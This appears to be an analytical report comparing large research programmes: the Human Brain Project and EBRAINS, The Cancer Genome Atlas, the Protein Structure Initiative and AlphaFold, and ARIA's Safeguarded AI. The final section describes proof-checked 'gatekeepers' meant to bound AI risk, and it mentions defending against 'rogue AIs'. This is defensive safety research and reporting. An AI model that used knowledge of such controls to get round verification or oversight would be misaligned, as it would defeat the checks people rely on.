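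Jirsa's clinical trial, EPINOV, planned to enrol 356 patients aged 12 to 65 at about a dozen French hospitals and randomly assign them to two groups, according to the registry entry copied in Veeva's *Improving Epilepsy Surgery Management and Prognosis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*. Surgeons see the model's results for only one group. According to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes, Jirsa's institute in Marseille, the researchers will compare how often patients in each group have seizures a year after surgery and check whether the model changed the surgeons' plans. Patients and doctors know who is in which group, which could affect how they report seizures, but the trial is still a much stronger test than looking back at old cases.

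The trial began in 2019 and still has no result. Pipa and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that they expected one within months, though in the previous sentence they had called the method "validated through the EPINOV trial". EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* describes a meeting in December 2025 where Jirsa and others discussed the trial. They expected the evaluation phase to finish in late 2026, with data analysis to follow. Huifang Wang presented two patients' cases at the meeting. In one, the model suggested that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue. Two selected cases can't show whether the method improves patients' outcomes on average. Even if the trial succeeds, VB-Tech, the company developing a commercial version, will have to test its own software before hospitals can adopt it.

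The HBP paid for only part of the work that its supporters now cite. It supported the modelling that made the trial possible, but France's national research agency gave the trial's project €5.28 million over six years, according to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing ceremony of RHU EPINOV project* (2023).

A good result would matter a great deal to patients, but it would answer only part of the HBP's original question. Jirsa told MedicalExpo e-Magazine that his models can show how brain activity changes but cannot show thoughts, because "brain activation is not cognition". He also said that researchers don't need to copy every detail of a brain to understand it at a larger scale.

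### The ten-year assessment

The Commission appointed Pipa and four other scientists to assess the whole project, and their verdict was strongly positive. They described the HBP's objective as developing a digital infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data, with the aim of understanding the brain better. By that standard the project did well, because it produced EBRAINS, which has about 160 tools that can work together.

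The panel also wrote that the human brain is "still not fully understood". This is a mild criticism, since nobody could reasonably have expected ten years of research to explain the brain fully. The panel credited the project with significant advances in understanding and mentioned research on subjects such as how a neuron's branches affect its behaviour. But most of the achievements in its summary are atlases, datasets, simulators, computer chips and medical technology. The panel did not set out which questions about the brain the HBP had hoped to answer in 2013 and how far it had got with each.

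The project's own targets had the same emphasis. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the first objective for the last phase was to establish EBRAINS and increase the use of its data and tools. Others were to provide a human brain atlas and make more models available. A manager could check all of these objectives without assessing whether understanding of memory or consciousness had improved.

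The HBP exceeded its targets on nine of the 15 performance indicators it set itself, and either met or fell short of them on the other six. It did especially well on the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models.

Some caution about the panel's verdict is reasonable. Its members were formally independent, but all had taken part in earlier reviews of the project. They relied heavily on HBP reports and brochures, and the interviewees they named were project leaders. Even so, they found the research on brain-inspired AI fragmented, wrote that robotics had no clear relationship to EBRAINS, and asked for the platform to become easier to use.

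The panel wrote that the HBP had received €607 million in EU funding, which seems to be a mistake. Other accounts put the EU's share at €406 million, which matches the sum of the Commission's four core grants (about €381 million) and its share of the supercomputing money (€25 million). The €607 million is probably the total including contributions from national governments and the partner institutions. Either way, the project received much less than the €1 billion that politicians had advertised.

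### How many people use it?

According to the panel's summary, EBRAINS had 8,475 "returning users" at 1,491 institutions when the HBP ended. Later in the assessment, the panel acknowledged that these figures do not separate out people who logged in only once, and that it did not know how many users came from outside the project.

Many institutions outside the HBP used EBRAINS. The HBP had 155 partner institutions over its lifetime, so even if all of them used the platform, more than 1,300 of the institutions counted were not partners. But an institution could be counted because one student opened an account, and the average was fewer than six users per institution.

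Training may also account for some of the total. The HBP taught about 5,500 people to use EBRAINS tools, and many of them probably opened accounts to do so. Some will have become regular users, but others may never have come back after the course. Monthly use is a more useful measure. About 1,500 different people used the human brain atlas each month in 2024, which is a respectable audience for a specialist atlas, though the figure doesn't show what they did with it.

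CORDIS reported that 60 hospitals had installed the project's Medical Informatics Platform, which lets researchers analyse patient records without moving them out of each hospital. But the number of installations doesn't measure use, and Pipa and colleagues wrote that use of the platform "has remained limited". The panel thought newer, more specialised systems for sharing patient data were working better. By 2023, ten hospitals were using one of these, which handles recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

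User counts can also be too low. Scientists can run NEST on their own computers, and some standard brain-imaging programs include versions of the Jülich maps that the atlas is based on. Someone who uses NEST or the maps this way may never log in to EBRAINS.

The HBP produced 3,137 publications, and EBRAINS counts more than 100 since January 2024 that its current grant produced or contributed to. These totals show that funded researchers published, but not that other scientists needed the platform. A stronger test would be to count papers by people with no HBP or EBRAINS funding who used a particular dataset or tool, and check whether they could easily have used something else. Neither the HBP's indicators nor the panel's assessment included such a count. Brain/MINDS's adoption of the data format is good independent evidence that one part of EBRAINS is useful, because Brain/MINDS is a foreign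 programme and had its own reasons to choose it.

The panel argued that EBRAINS would be doing well for a young platform even if it had fewer outside users than the figures suggest. That may be right, but the panel didn't compare EBRAINS with another platform of similar age and cost.

### Could the project have done better?

Yves Frégnac, one of the two neuroscientists who set out the case against the HBP's plans in 2014, returned to the subject in a 2023 essay in the journal *eNeuro*. His institute's website carries the opening of the essay under the title *Le projet européen The Human Brain Project aurait-il pu mieux faire ?* ("Could the European Human Brain Project have done better?"). He wrote that the leaders of a project with this much money feel that it must go on as planned, so they tend not to answer even well-aimed criticism. He wanted to discuss "what could have been done instead,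 for a better science?"

Frégnac said that he was judging the project's scientific strategy, not the quality of its products. He hadn't used its platforms, which limits what he can say about EBRAINS. But this is also some evidence that the platforms' reach was limited, because he was the kind of scientist who might have been expected to need them. He had spent almost 15 years coordinating the biology in European projects that combined experiments with computing, and he took part in the HBP's first phase.

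He is asking what else the money could have bought, which performance indicators can't measure. For instance, the EU's €406 million would have paid for about 160 European Research Council Advanced Grants, which give an established scientist up to €2.5 million to pursue a question of their own. Those scientists would probably have learned a lot about the brain, but they would have had little reason to build a shared atlas or catalogue. Which use of the money was better depends on whether the HBP's planners were right that neuroscientists mainly needed a way to combine their data.

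The project's defenders think the planners were right. Pipa and colleagues argued that smaller projects could not have brought so many disciplines together. They accepted that some outsiders saw a lack of focus, but thought the project's flexibility had let it respond to rapid changes in neuroscience and AI. Katrin Amunts, the project's former scientific director, did not address Frégnac directly. In EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, she described the goal as changing "the way neuroscience is done in the age of digital tools and computing", and she said the project had succeeded.

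If the goal was to change how neuroscientists work, Amunts has a fair case, since a shared atlas and common data formats do that. But the change is only valuable if it leads to more discoveries, and Frégnac was asking about the science. The epilepsy research doesn't settle the argument either. It brought together mathematicians, surgeons and imaging specialists, as the defenders would hope, but it also had its own national grant and clinical leadership, so a smaller project might have managed it.

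### Who pays when the mission ends

EBRAINS gets its money from EU projects and fees from its national members, according to CORDIS. It has organised its services through "national nodes", which are groups of institutions in eleven countries.

EBRAINS announced that the Commission had granted it €38 million for 2024 to 2026, to be divided among 59 institutions in 16 countries. That is less than €13 million a year, compared with about €43 million a year in the last phase of the HBP. The earlier money also paid for a lot of research, so the cut to the platform was smaller than these figures suggest. Still, the new grant averages roughly €215,000 a year per institution, enough for only a few engineers.

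The grant still states the original mission. Its overarching goal is "a deeper understanding of brain structure and function", along with better treatments, according to CORDIS's *European hub in neuroscience research*. The call for the next grant emphasizes the platform more. Its purpose, according to CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*, is to support the "excellence and attractiveness" of EBRAINS by running services, advancing discoveries and attracting users, including companies. Applicants must add AI tools, develop large AI models for neuroscience and build a platform for testing brain-inspired AI.

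This could be the start of the goal displacement that Merton described. A platform needs users to justify its funding, and companies may be easier to count than discoveries. But scientific advances are still among the call's requirements, and a platform nobody wanted to use would produce few of them. The next grant will be better evidence, because it will show whether EBRAINS is judged on what its users discover or only on how many it has.

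The new grant is worth €32 million. Applications closed on 16 June 2026, and applicants were due to hear the result in October, according to the European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition*. No winner was public by early December. The Commission wrote the call specifically for EBRAINS, so the timing may be a bigger concern than who wins. The agency plans to sign the agreement in February 2027 and start the project that June.

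That leaves a gap of five months after the current grant ends. CINECA's *EBRAINS 2.0*, a page from one of the supercomputing centres, also gives December 2026 as the end date. Member fees and smaller EU projects can cover some of the work, and the Commission could extend the existing grant, but EBRAINS has not announced an extension. It had a shorter gap between the end of the HBP in September 2023 and the start of the current grant the following January. The call is for a "robust and continuously available service", which is difficult to provide when the main funding is interrupted.

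EBRAINS hopes to solve this by becoming a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body through which several EU countries can run a shared digital project. It is using €1.43 million of EU money for 18 months of preparations, which it expects to finish in November 2027. The plan includes a cost estimate and legally binding commitments from members, with full operation from 2029 to 2036. The new legal form would give the platform a more secure owner, but governments would still have to agree to fund it.

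EBRAINS could charge users instead. Pipa and colleagues expected it to move from free early access towards private investment, and thought it would have to convince companies that the platform was worth paying for. They warned that its programs have different software licences, which makes them harder to sell as a package. Charging would also provide evidence of demand that the user counts don't. But it could drive away the small university laboratories that most need a free service, and the companies that stayed might want tools for medical products more than answers about how the brain works.

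## The Cancer Genome Atlas and the Protein Structure Initiative: two finished resource programmes

It is too early to know how much EBRAINS and the BRAIN Initiative's cell atlases will add to neuroscientists' understanding of the brain. Two American programmes have longer records. The Cancer Genome Atlas, which ended in 2018, catalogued the genetic changes in tumours, and the Protein Structure Initiative, which ended in 2015, worked out the shapes of proteins in bulk. Both delivered most of what they promised, despite objections from scientists who thought the products would be of little use.

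### A catalogue of tumours

Preventing and curing cancer is an open-ended mission. In February 2005 the Working Group on Biomedical Technology, which advised the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), proposed a more limited project. Its *Recommendation for a Human Cancer Genome Project* (2005) called for a search for every genetic change that occurs at significant frequency in any major type of cancer. The early plan was to sequence DNA from at least 12,500 tumours, 250 from each of 50 types, according to the news report *In Battling Cancer, a Genome Project Is Proposed* (2005).

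NCI and NHGRI started smaller, with a three-year pilot that cost $100 million. They chose lung, brain and ovarian cancer, according to the National Cancer Institute's *TCGA Timeline and Milestones*. They generally favoured cancers with a poor prognosis for which hospitals could supply enough good tissue from consenting patients.

For each patient, the project's laboratories compared DNA from the tumour with DNA from healthy tissue, usually blood. If a change appeared only in the tumour, the cancer had acquired it. Most mutations in a tumour do not help it grow, so analysts looked for genes that had changed in many patients. Other laboratories measured which genes were active and which had extra or missing copies.

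The sequencing centres began with 601 selected genes. In March 2009 they moved to more than 6,000 genetic sequences, and three months later they started using new machines that could read all of a tumour's protein-coding genes, or its whole genome. The ASCO Post's *NIH Completes Genomic Analysis of 33 Cancer Types* quotes Carolyn Hutter, who led NHGRI's part of the work, as saying that the analysis the project had proposed "wasn't even possible" at the start. The Atlas therefore depended on the fall in sequencing costs, which NHGRI was also supporting with its $1,000 genome grants.

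The Cancer Genome Atlas' *Program Overview* describes how a coordinating centre put the data into public databases as they came in. Anyone could download the open data, but researchers had to apply for data that might identify a patient. The archive moved to a new repository in 2012 and in 2016 to NCI's Genomic Data Commons, which also holds data from other programmes. NCI is a permanent agency, so the archive has had a more secure owner than EBRAINS has.

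By 2018 the Atlas had covered 33 types of cancer, with more than 20,000 samples from about 11,000 patients. It had produced over 2.5 petabytes of data, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*. Total funding was over $300 million. NHGRI wrote that the programme had surpassed its goal of 20 to 25 cancer types, but that was the goal after the pilot. The 2005 plan had been for 50. The Atlas covered two-thirds of that number and nearly 90% of the tumours originally planned, which is still a good result for a project that depended on technology not yet available when it was planned.

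### Whether it helped patients

George Miklos, a geneticist who had advised Celera on its human genome project, attacked the plan for the Cancer Genome Atlas in *Nature Biotechnology* in May 2005. Supporters believed the project could lead to personalised cures for each of 50 cancers, according to the summary *A Giant Misstep in the War on Cancer?* (2005). Miklos thought it would do very little for patients. He later called it "so shallow it's worthless" from a clinical point of view, Begley reported in *This is no way to cure cancer*.

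One reason for doubt was that the project would mostly study primary tumours, the first to form, whereas most deaths from solid cancers occur because the cancer has spread. An opinion article in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2007) argued that surgeons can cure a solid tumour if they remove it before any cells have escaped. Its author wanted to spend the money instead on early detection and on studying the properties of cells that are going to spread.

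The best evidence against Miklos concerns cancer of the womb lining. In 2013 the Atlas sorted 373 of these tumours into four groups by their genetic changes. Patients in one group, whose tumours had a faulty POLE gene, did very well even when the tumours looked aggressive under a microscope.

León-Castillo, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular Classification of the PORTEC-3 Trial for High-Risk Endometrial Cancer*, tested a simpler version of these groups on 410 patients from a finished trial that had compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy. Among patients with POLE tumours who had radiotherapy alone, 97% were alive without a recurrence after five years, so chemotherapy could hardly have helped them. In the group with the worst outlook, adding chemotherapy raised that figure from 36% to 59%. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from a retrospective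 analysis of small groups within the trial. Still, the international staging system for womb cancer has used the groups since 2023, and doctors can now spare some patients a toxic treatment.

The Atlas's record in brain cancer is weaker. In September 2008 it published its first analysis of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using the 601 genes it had chosen. The same month Parsons, Jones and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published *An Integrated Genomic Analysis of Human Glioblastoma Multiforme* (2008). They examined more than 20,000 genes in only 22 tumours and found mutations in IDH1, a gene that nobody had connected with brain cancer. The Atlas's paper didn't report these mutations. Doctors now use IDH mutations to classify brain tumours, and in 2024 US regulators approved a drug that targets them.

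The Atlas's larger sample could not help its scientists find a gene they had not chosen to sequence. Their list of 601 genes reflected what biologists already suspected, an example of Galison's warning that instruments have theory built into them. The Atlas did better once its scientists could sequence every gene, and its 2015 study of slower-growing brain tumours strengthened the case for classifying them by IDH status.

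Miklos was wrong to call the project worthless to patients. But matching patients more accurately to existing treatments is a much smaller benefit than personalised cures for 50 cancers, and nobody can say whether $300 million spent on early detection would have saved more lives.

### Protein structures on a production line

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can do. DNA gives the order of the amino acids, but in 2000 nobody could reliably work out the shape from the order. Researchers usually had to make the protein, crystallise it and fire X-rays at the crystal. In the early 1990s Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues spent more than two years solving one large protein this way. By 2008 the centre he ran was solving about 180 structures a year, according to the journal Science (2008).

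Joachimiak's centre belonged to the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), which the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, had launched in 2000. Its long-range goal was to make the structures of most proteins "easily obtainable" from their DNA sequences, as NIGMS (2007) put it. The PSI's managers did not intend to solve every protein in the laboratory. Their plan was to:

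1. group known proteins into families with similar sequences;
2. choose a representative of each family;
3. solve the representative's structure by experiment;
4. use that structure as a template for computer models of its relatives, a method called homology modelling.

The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) gave priority to large protein families, where one structure could serve as a template for the most relatives. In March 2005, 36% of the 7,677 families in a standard catalogue had at least one known structure, according to *The Sorcerer II Global Ocean Sampling Expedition*. The PSI called a structure unique if its sequence was less than 30% identical to that of any protein already solved, because modellers had trouble predicting a protein's shape from such a distant relative.

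The programme had three phases. The totals below for the first two come from *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021).

| Phase | Years | Main task | Total structures by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-1 | 2000–2005 | Build automated pipelines at nine centres | More than 1,100 |
| PSI-2 | 2005–2010 | Solve structures in bulk, mainly at four large centres | More than 4,800 |
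| PSI:Biology | 2010–2015 | Use the pipelines on problems that biologists considered important | About 7,000 |

The final total is uncertain. Michalska and Joachimiak give more than 9,400, but *Structural Biology Highlights*, from RCSB PDB, the US team that runs the main public archive of protein structures, gives nearly 7,000. The counts for the PSI centres in Michalska and Joachimiak's own table add up to about 6,900, so the lower figure is probably right.

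The PSI comfortably beat its main target, which was NIGMS's promise of more than 4,000 structures by 2010. The first two phases were due to cost $765 million, according to NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*. Supporters calculated that the cost per structure had fallen from about $250,000 in 2000 to $66,000 in 2008. The panel put it at nearly $100,000, probably because it included more of the programme's spending.

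### A successful programme with a bad review

In *An idea whose time has gone* (2007), Gregory Petsko, a structural biologist at Brandeis University, argued that the PSI should stop even if it met all its goals. He thought a structure was valuable only as part of an effort to understand what a protein does. Solving structures in isolation, he wrote, had no more intellectual content than "assembling a car".

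Petsko gave the example of the leukaemia drug Gleevec, whose target protein has an open and a closed form. When chemists were developing the drug, they had only the structure of the open form, but Gleevec binds to the closed one. A catalogue with one structure per protein could therefore mislead the people it was meant to help. Petsko also calculated that the PSI's $60 million a year would pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants.

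Petsko accused the PSI of making its targets easier for the second phase by setting goals so vague that it could hardly miss them. This was only partly fair. NIGMS had set a target of 3,000 new structures with different sequences, although another goal, to "facilitate the use of structures by the broad scientific community", was vague. Petsko argued more persuasively that hitting the 3,000-structure target might not matter.

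A review panel chaired by Janet Smith of the University of Michigan reached much the same view that December. It called the pipelines "highly successful" and praised the technology. For instance, about 75% of the scientists using Stanford's X-ray facility could by then collect their data from their own laboratories. But the panel found the ideas behind the programme "seriously flawed" for three main reasons.

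The PSI's mission was open-ended because it aimed to cover the families of proteins, and geneticists kept finding new ones. An analysis at the time sorted known proteins into about 300,000 groups, of which roughly 10,000 included a known structure. The PSI had supplied about 15% of those, or less than 1% of all the groups. Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most new families were tiny and that most newly discovered proteins fell into existing ones. He had a good point, because a few structures from large families can cover many proteins, even if they cover a small share of the families.

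Second, homology models were still too rough to show how most proteins work, and the panel doubted that they would improve enough in the next five to ten years. It also noted that the PSI had spent only a small fraction of its budget on improving them. This was odd, because the programme would need a model for almost every protein it hoped to cover.

Third, few biologists were using the results. The PSI deposited its structures in the Protein Data Bank, the worldwide public archive, but most biologists didn't use the archive and many could not have interpreted its structures. NIGMS did not set up a store for the PSI's laboratory materials until 2006, and it was still building a central website when the panel met. The centres had little incentive to follow up an interesting structure because their main targets were for the number of new structures. This is a fairly clear case of Merton's goal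 displacement, even though each structure was good.

NIGMS tried to correct this with PSI:Biology, which sent the centres to work with biologists on difficult proteins. In 2013, automatic federal budget cuts reduced NIH's budget by 5%. Jon Lorsch, who became director of NIGMS that August, thought the institute should prioritise research that scientists proposed themselves. The next month, NIGMS announced that it would wind down the PSI. An advisory council had concluded that the programme was successful but had run its course, according to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*. Steven Almo, who led one of the centres, was disappointed because the new phase was only just becoming productive.

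The closure probably did less for individual scientists than Petsko hoped. Berg had estimated in 2008 that closing the PSI would raise the share of the NIGMS budget going to ordinary structural biology grants from about 6.3% to 6.7%, and that former PSI researchers would then compete for the same money.

The PSI ended on 30 June 2015. Its methods also proved useful outside the programme. Another NIH institute had opened two similar centres for infectious diseases in 2007, and outside scientists nominated more than half of the proteins whose structures the centres solved. The centres later produced about 10% of the first 1,200 structures of proteins from the Covid-19 virus, according to Michalska and Joachimiak.

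### What AlphaFold owes to the programme

In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as experiments could determine them. It did so in CASP, a contest held every two years in which modellers predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. DeepMind had trained the system on roughly 132,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank.

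AlphaFold raised the share of human protein sequence with a known or predicted structure from 48% to 76%, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. The number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29. This comes close to the PSI's promise to make most structures easy to obtain from DNA sequences.

Some scientists therefore think programmes like the PSI were worthwhile after all. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022) argue in *The evolution of structural genomics* that AlphaFold depended directly on the Protein Data Bank's broad coverage of proteins, which these programmes had set out to provide. They conclude that critics of a similar programme in Japan judged it too hastily. Standley worked at the data bank's Japanese branch while that programme was running, and Joachimiak ran a PSI centre, so both reviews have authors with a stake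 in the question. AlphaFold certainly needed the Protein Data Bank, but that does not show how much the PSI contributed.

The archive held 177,806 entries by 2020, according to *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, and the PSI's 7,000 or so structures made up about 4% of them. But the PSI's structures were unusually varied. The 2007 panel found that 71% of the protein chains the PSI had solved were novel, compared with 16% of those solved outside its four large centres. The PSI also supplied many of CASP's test proteins in the 2000s. Modellers need a steady supply of unfamiliar structures to find out whose method works, so providing these test proteins may have mattered as much as providing training data.

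Other laboratories would have solved some of these proteins anyway. The panel noted that these laboratories' output of novel structures fell as the PSI's grew, perhaps because they were leaving that work to the PSI. By one count, Japan's programme had covered 1,192 families and the PSI 597. But most crystallographers prefer proteins they already have a reason to study. *An estimated 5% of new protein structures solved today* (Mistry, Kloppmann and colleagues, 2013) found that, as late as 2013, only about 5% of new structures came from a family that had none before. Without the PSI and its foreign equivalents, the archive would probably have been almost as large but more repetitive.

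Someone could test how much that would have mattered by retraining AlphaFold without the PSI's structures. The closest evidence comes from *OpenFold*, which describes an open copy of AlphaFold 2 that researchers trained from scratch. They drastically cut the amount and variety of its training data, in some cases removing nearly all examples of a common type of structure, and the model still predicted the structures of unfamiliar proteins remarkably well. They did not remove the PSI's structures specifically, but the result suggests that AlphaFold would have worked without the PSI, perhaps with somewhat worse results on unusual proteins.

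AlphaFold also depended on the rapid growth in known protein sequences, which the panel had counted against the PSI because it made the programme's goal look unattainable in 2007. The system compares a protein with many related sequences, since amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together as a protein evolves. In 2020 those sequences helped AlphaFold predict structures that the PSI had never determined.

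### How long the benefits took

The Atlas described the four groups of womb cancer seven years after its launch, and they entered the international staging system ten years after that. AlphaFold came 20 years after the PSI's launch, 13 years after the critical review and five years after the programme closed. Some benefits came much sooner. Other crystallographers were using the PSI's automated equipment by 2007, and some individual structures were useful within a few years.

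Standley describes one such case from around 2008, when he was trying to work out what a human immune protein does. He noticed that it resembled a bacterial protein of known structure but unknown function. Both had a cluster of amino acids found in enzymes that cut RNA, and experiments confirmed that the human protein was one of these enzymes. Researchers have since shown that suppressing it can help immune cells attack tumours. This is a good answer to Petsko's claim that structures solved in isolation have little value, though one success from thousands of structures doesn't show how often such structures prove useful.

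Supporters of the PSI had foreseen its main use in general terms. In 1996 the geneticist Eric Lander listed identifying all the basic shapes of proteins among ten goals for biology after the genome project, and NIGMS named research on structure prediction among the expected benefits. But nobody at NIGMS could have planned for AlphaFold's method, because the AI advances behind it came mostly after 2012. The panel's doubts about modelling over the next five to ten years proved correct, and the evidence available in 2007 gave a funder good reason to share them.

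David Baker of the University of Washington told Science in 2008 that the PSI's structures would also be a great help in designing new proteins, and added, "I don't think that was anticipated originally." Baker won a share of a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on protein design, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the rest.

Of these two delays, a funder could have planned only for the Atlas's. Its route to the clinic was the expected one, in which researchers find a pattern, test it on patients and change the guidelines, so a funder could have budgeted for each step from the start. The PSI's largest benefit depended on an advance in another field, which its managers could neither schedule nor pay for. They could only keep the structures available to whoever might need them, and they managed this mainly because the structures were in the Protein Data Bank, which was older than the PSI and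 did not close with it. For the PSI's own website, the committees that planned the closure recommended only "possible continued support", according to NIGMS's *Research Resources* (2016).

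## Safeguarded AI: a safety programme refocused on a toolkit

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government created to fund high-risk research. In 2024 the programme set out to show that AI could safely run something like an electricity grid, provided a computer had first checked a proof that the risk stayed below a set limit. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the plan and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme's managers made the change because they expected AI companies to develop abilities the programme had planned to fund.

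### A proof before the system may act

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the programme's thesis, ARIA's term for a founding plan. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, began it with the limits of testing. Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to a fixed set of questions, it might give one to a question nobody asked. Experts who try to provoke bad behaviour can't try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation within a defined range, including those nobody had tested.

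Formal verification can provide such a guarantee by proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification and having a computer check the proof. But it takes a lot of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Most of that effort goes into finding a proof. Checking one is mechanical, so a small, simple program can do it. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for proofs, as long as people trust the checker.

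Suppose an AI system runs the pump for a village's water tank and tries to pump when electricity is cheap. The tank is 100 centimetres deep.

1. The world model is a mathematical description of the tank. In this model, the pump raises the water by at most 8 centimetres a minute, nothing else raises it, and the level sensor has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any day.
2. The specification sets the acceptable risk. The chance of an overflow on any day must be below 1 in 10,000.
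3. The proof shows that the system meets the specification. The system reads the level every minute, and a second AI system proves that it keeps the pump off at every possible reading of 90 centimetres or more. Water below 90 centimetres can't rise past 98 within a minute, and water above 90 can't rise at all. A tank that starts below 98 therefore can't overflow while the sensor works, which leaves a risk of at most 1 in 100,000.
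4. The checker goes through every step. If the proof is valid, the operators can switch the system on. If the system would still pump at a reading of 93, the proof fails, and the developers can use that example to retrain it.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Its guarantee applies only to the tank in the model. If the real tank has no roof and the engineers forgot to include rain in the model, the proof will still pass, but a storm can flood the village. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the world models.

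His own sample specification was more ambitious. It required a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system would harm someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. Proving that a system meets this requirement takes a mathematical definition of "harm", which is easy to write for an overflowing tank and very hard for a general-purpose assistant that advises millions of people.

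### The original three technical areas

Dalrymple planned each technical area as an answer to an objection.

- Tooling was for people who thought nobody could specify mathematically what "safe" means in the real world. Teams would build a language in which experts without mathematical training could describe a power grid or an epidemic, along with software to check proofs.
- Machine learning was for people who thought a provably safe system could not compete with an ordinary one. A single organisation would adapt frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, to write world models, search for proofs and train systems that were easy to verify. It would then demonstrate, in simulation, a controller that had a proven limit on risk and still performed better than unproven ones.
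- Applications were for people who thought nobody would use such systems. Teams would persuade an organisation to run one in its everyday operations.

Work on the toolkit began with mathematical theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, seven of them now closed. Together, the projects are to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams to turn the theory into software that people could use. Nine teams won funding for the first stage of the applications work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

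Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would produce an international consensus that people should use frontier AI only inside systems with proven limits on risk. One such system might eventually defend humanity against "rogue AIs". Using a simple game-theory model, he concluded that rival developers would keep to such an agreement if the safe route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn in the meantime. The applications were therefore partly a way to earn enough money that developers would be willing to wait.

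### What changed in November 2025

The machine-learning award was close to going ahead. Up to five teams had received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Under ARIA's call for proposals, the winner was to work from early 2026 until the end of 2027 and report against technical milestones.

ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), explains why the agency stopped the funding competition. Four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams, because he now expected many of the abilities they would develop to "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive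 agreed.

Dalrymple also wanted to extend the toolkit from systems that control physical equipment to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which traffic may pass between networks. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

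A US military research programme called HACMS was a good precedent. Between 2012 and 2017 it built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

In 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May.

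| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that a gatekeeper can safeguard many valuable uses of AI | Make formal verification much faster and able to handle larger and more varied systems |
| Route to lower AI risk | International consensus on using frontier AI only with proven limits on risk | A society that is harder to harm, starting with more secure software |
| Tooling | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | The same, redesigned for large numbers of AI agents and a wider range of systems |
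| Machine learning | A controller with proven limits on risk that outperforms unproven ones | Cancelled |
| First applications | Energy grids, supply chains, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity, with grids and other physical systems later |
| Final demonstration | An AI system that improves on existing operations in at least one field | Verified components that users can compare with what they have now |

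The programme kept much of its mathematics. Ammann still wants to limit the harm a system causes compared with doing nothing, and wants proofs about neural networks that control physical equipment. The original machine-learning plan also included ways for people affected by a system to help decide what risks were acceptable, and that work is now part of tooling.

The purpose changed more than the products. Ammann mentions the gatekeeper only when describing the first thesis and doesn't mention rogue AIs at all. Ammann explains that timely international consensus had become less likely, so the programme would work on society's resilience instead. The Human Brain Project never made nearly as clear a statement about giving up its simulated brain.

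ARIA has been less clear elsewhere. It introduced the November 2025 interview by saying that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. When Ammann took over, the main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, described "building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI" as the core mission and said that this mission remained the same. The first thesis included a toolkit, but as a means of building gatekeepers. Someone who joined the programme in 2026 and read only that page could easily mistake the toolkit for the programme's goal.

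### What happened to the applications

ARIA let existing projects in the original applications work finish but cancelled the second stage, because it concluded that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The plan had been to offer powerful AI through a restricted channel with proven limits, as a safer alternative to a general chatbot. This would reduce the danger only if people couldn't get equally powerful AI without the restrictions.

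The first-stage teams had been finding out what users needed. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is now working with companies on AI tools for them. This is useful preparation, but the programme has dropped the call for applications that would have funded the next step. Work on physical systems is therefore postponed with no set date, though Ammann is considering another call in 2027, the programme's last year.

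Their replacement is better funded. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and one independent team to attack it. The agency now lists eight projects and £22 million in funding. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone spends another week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

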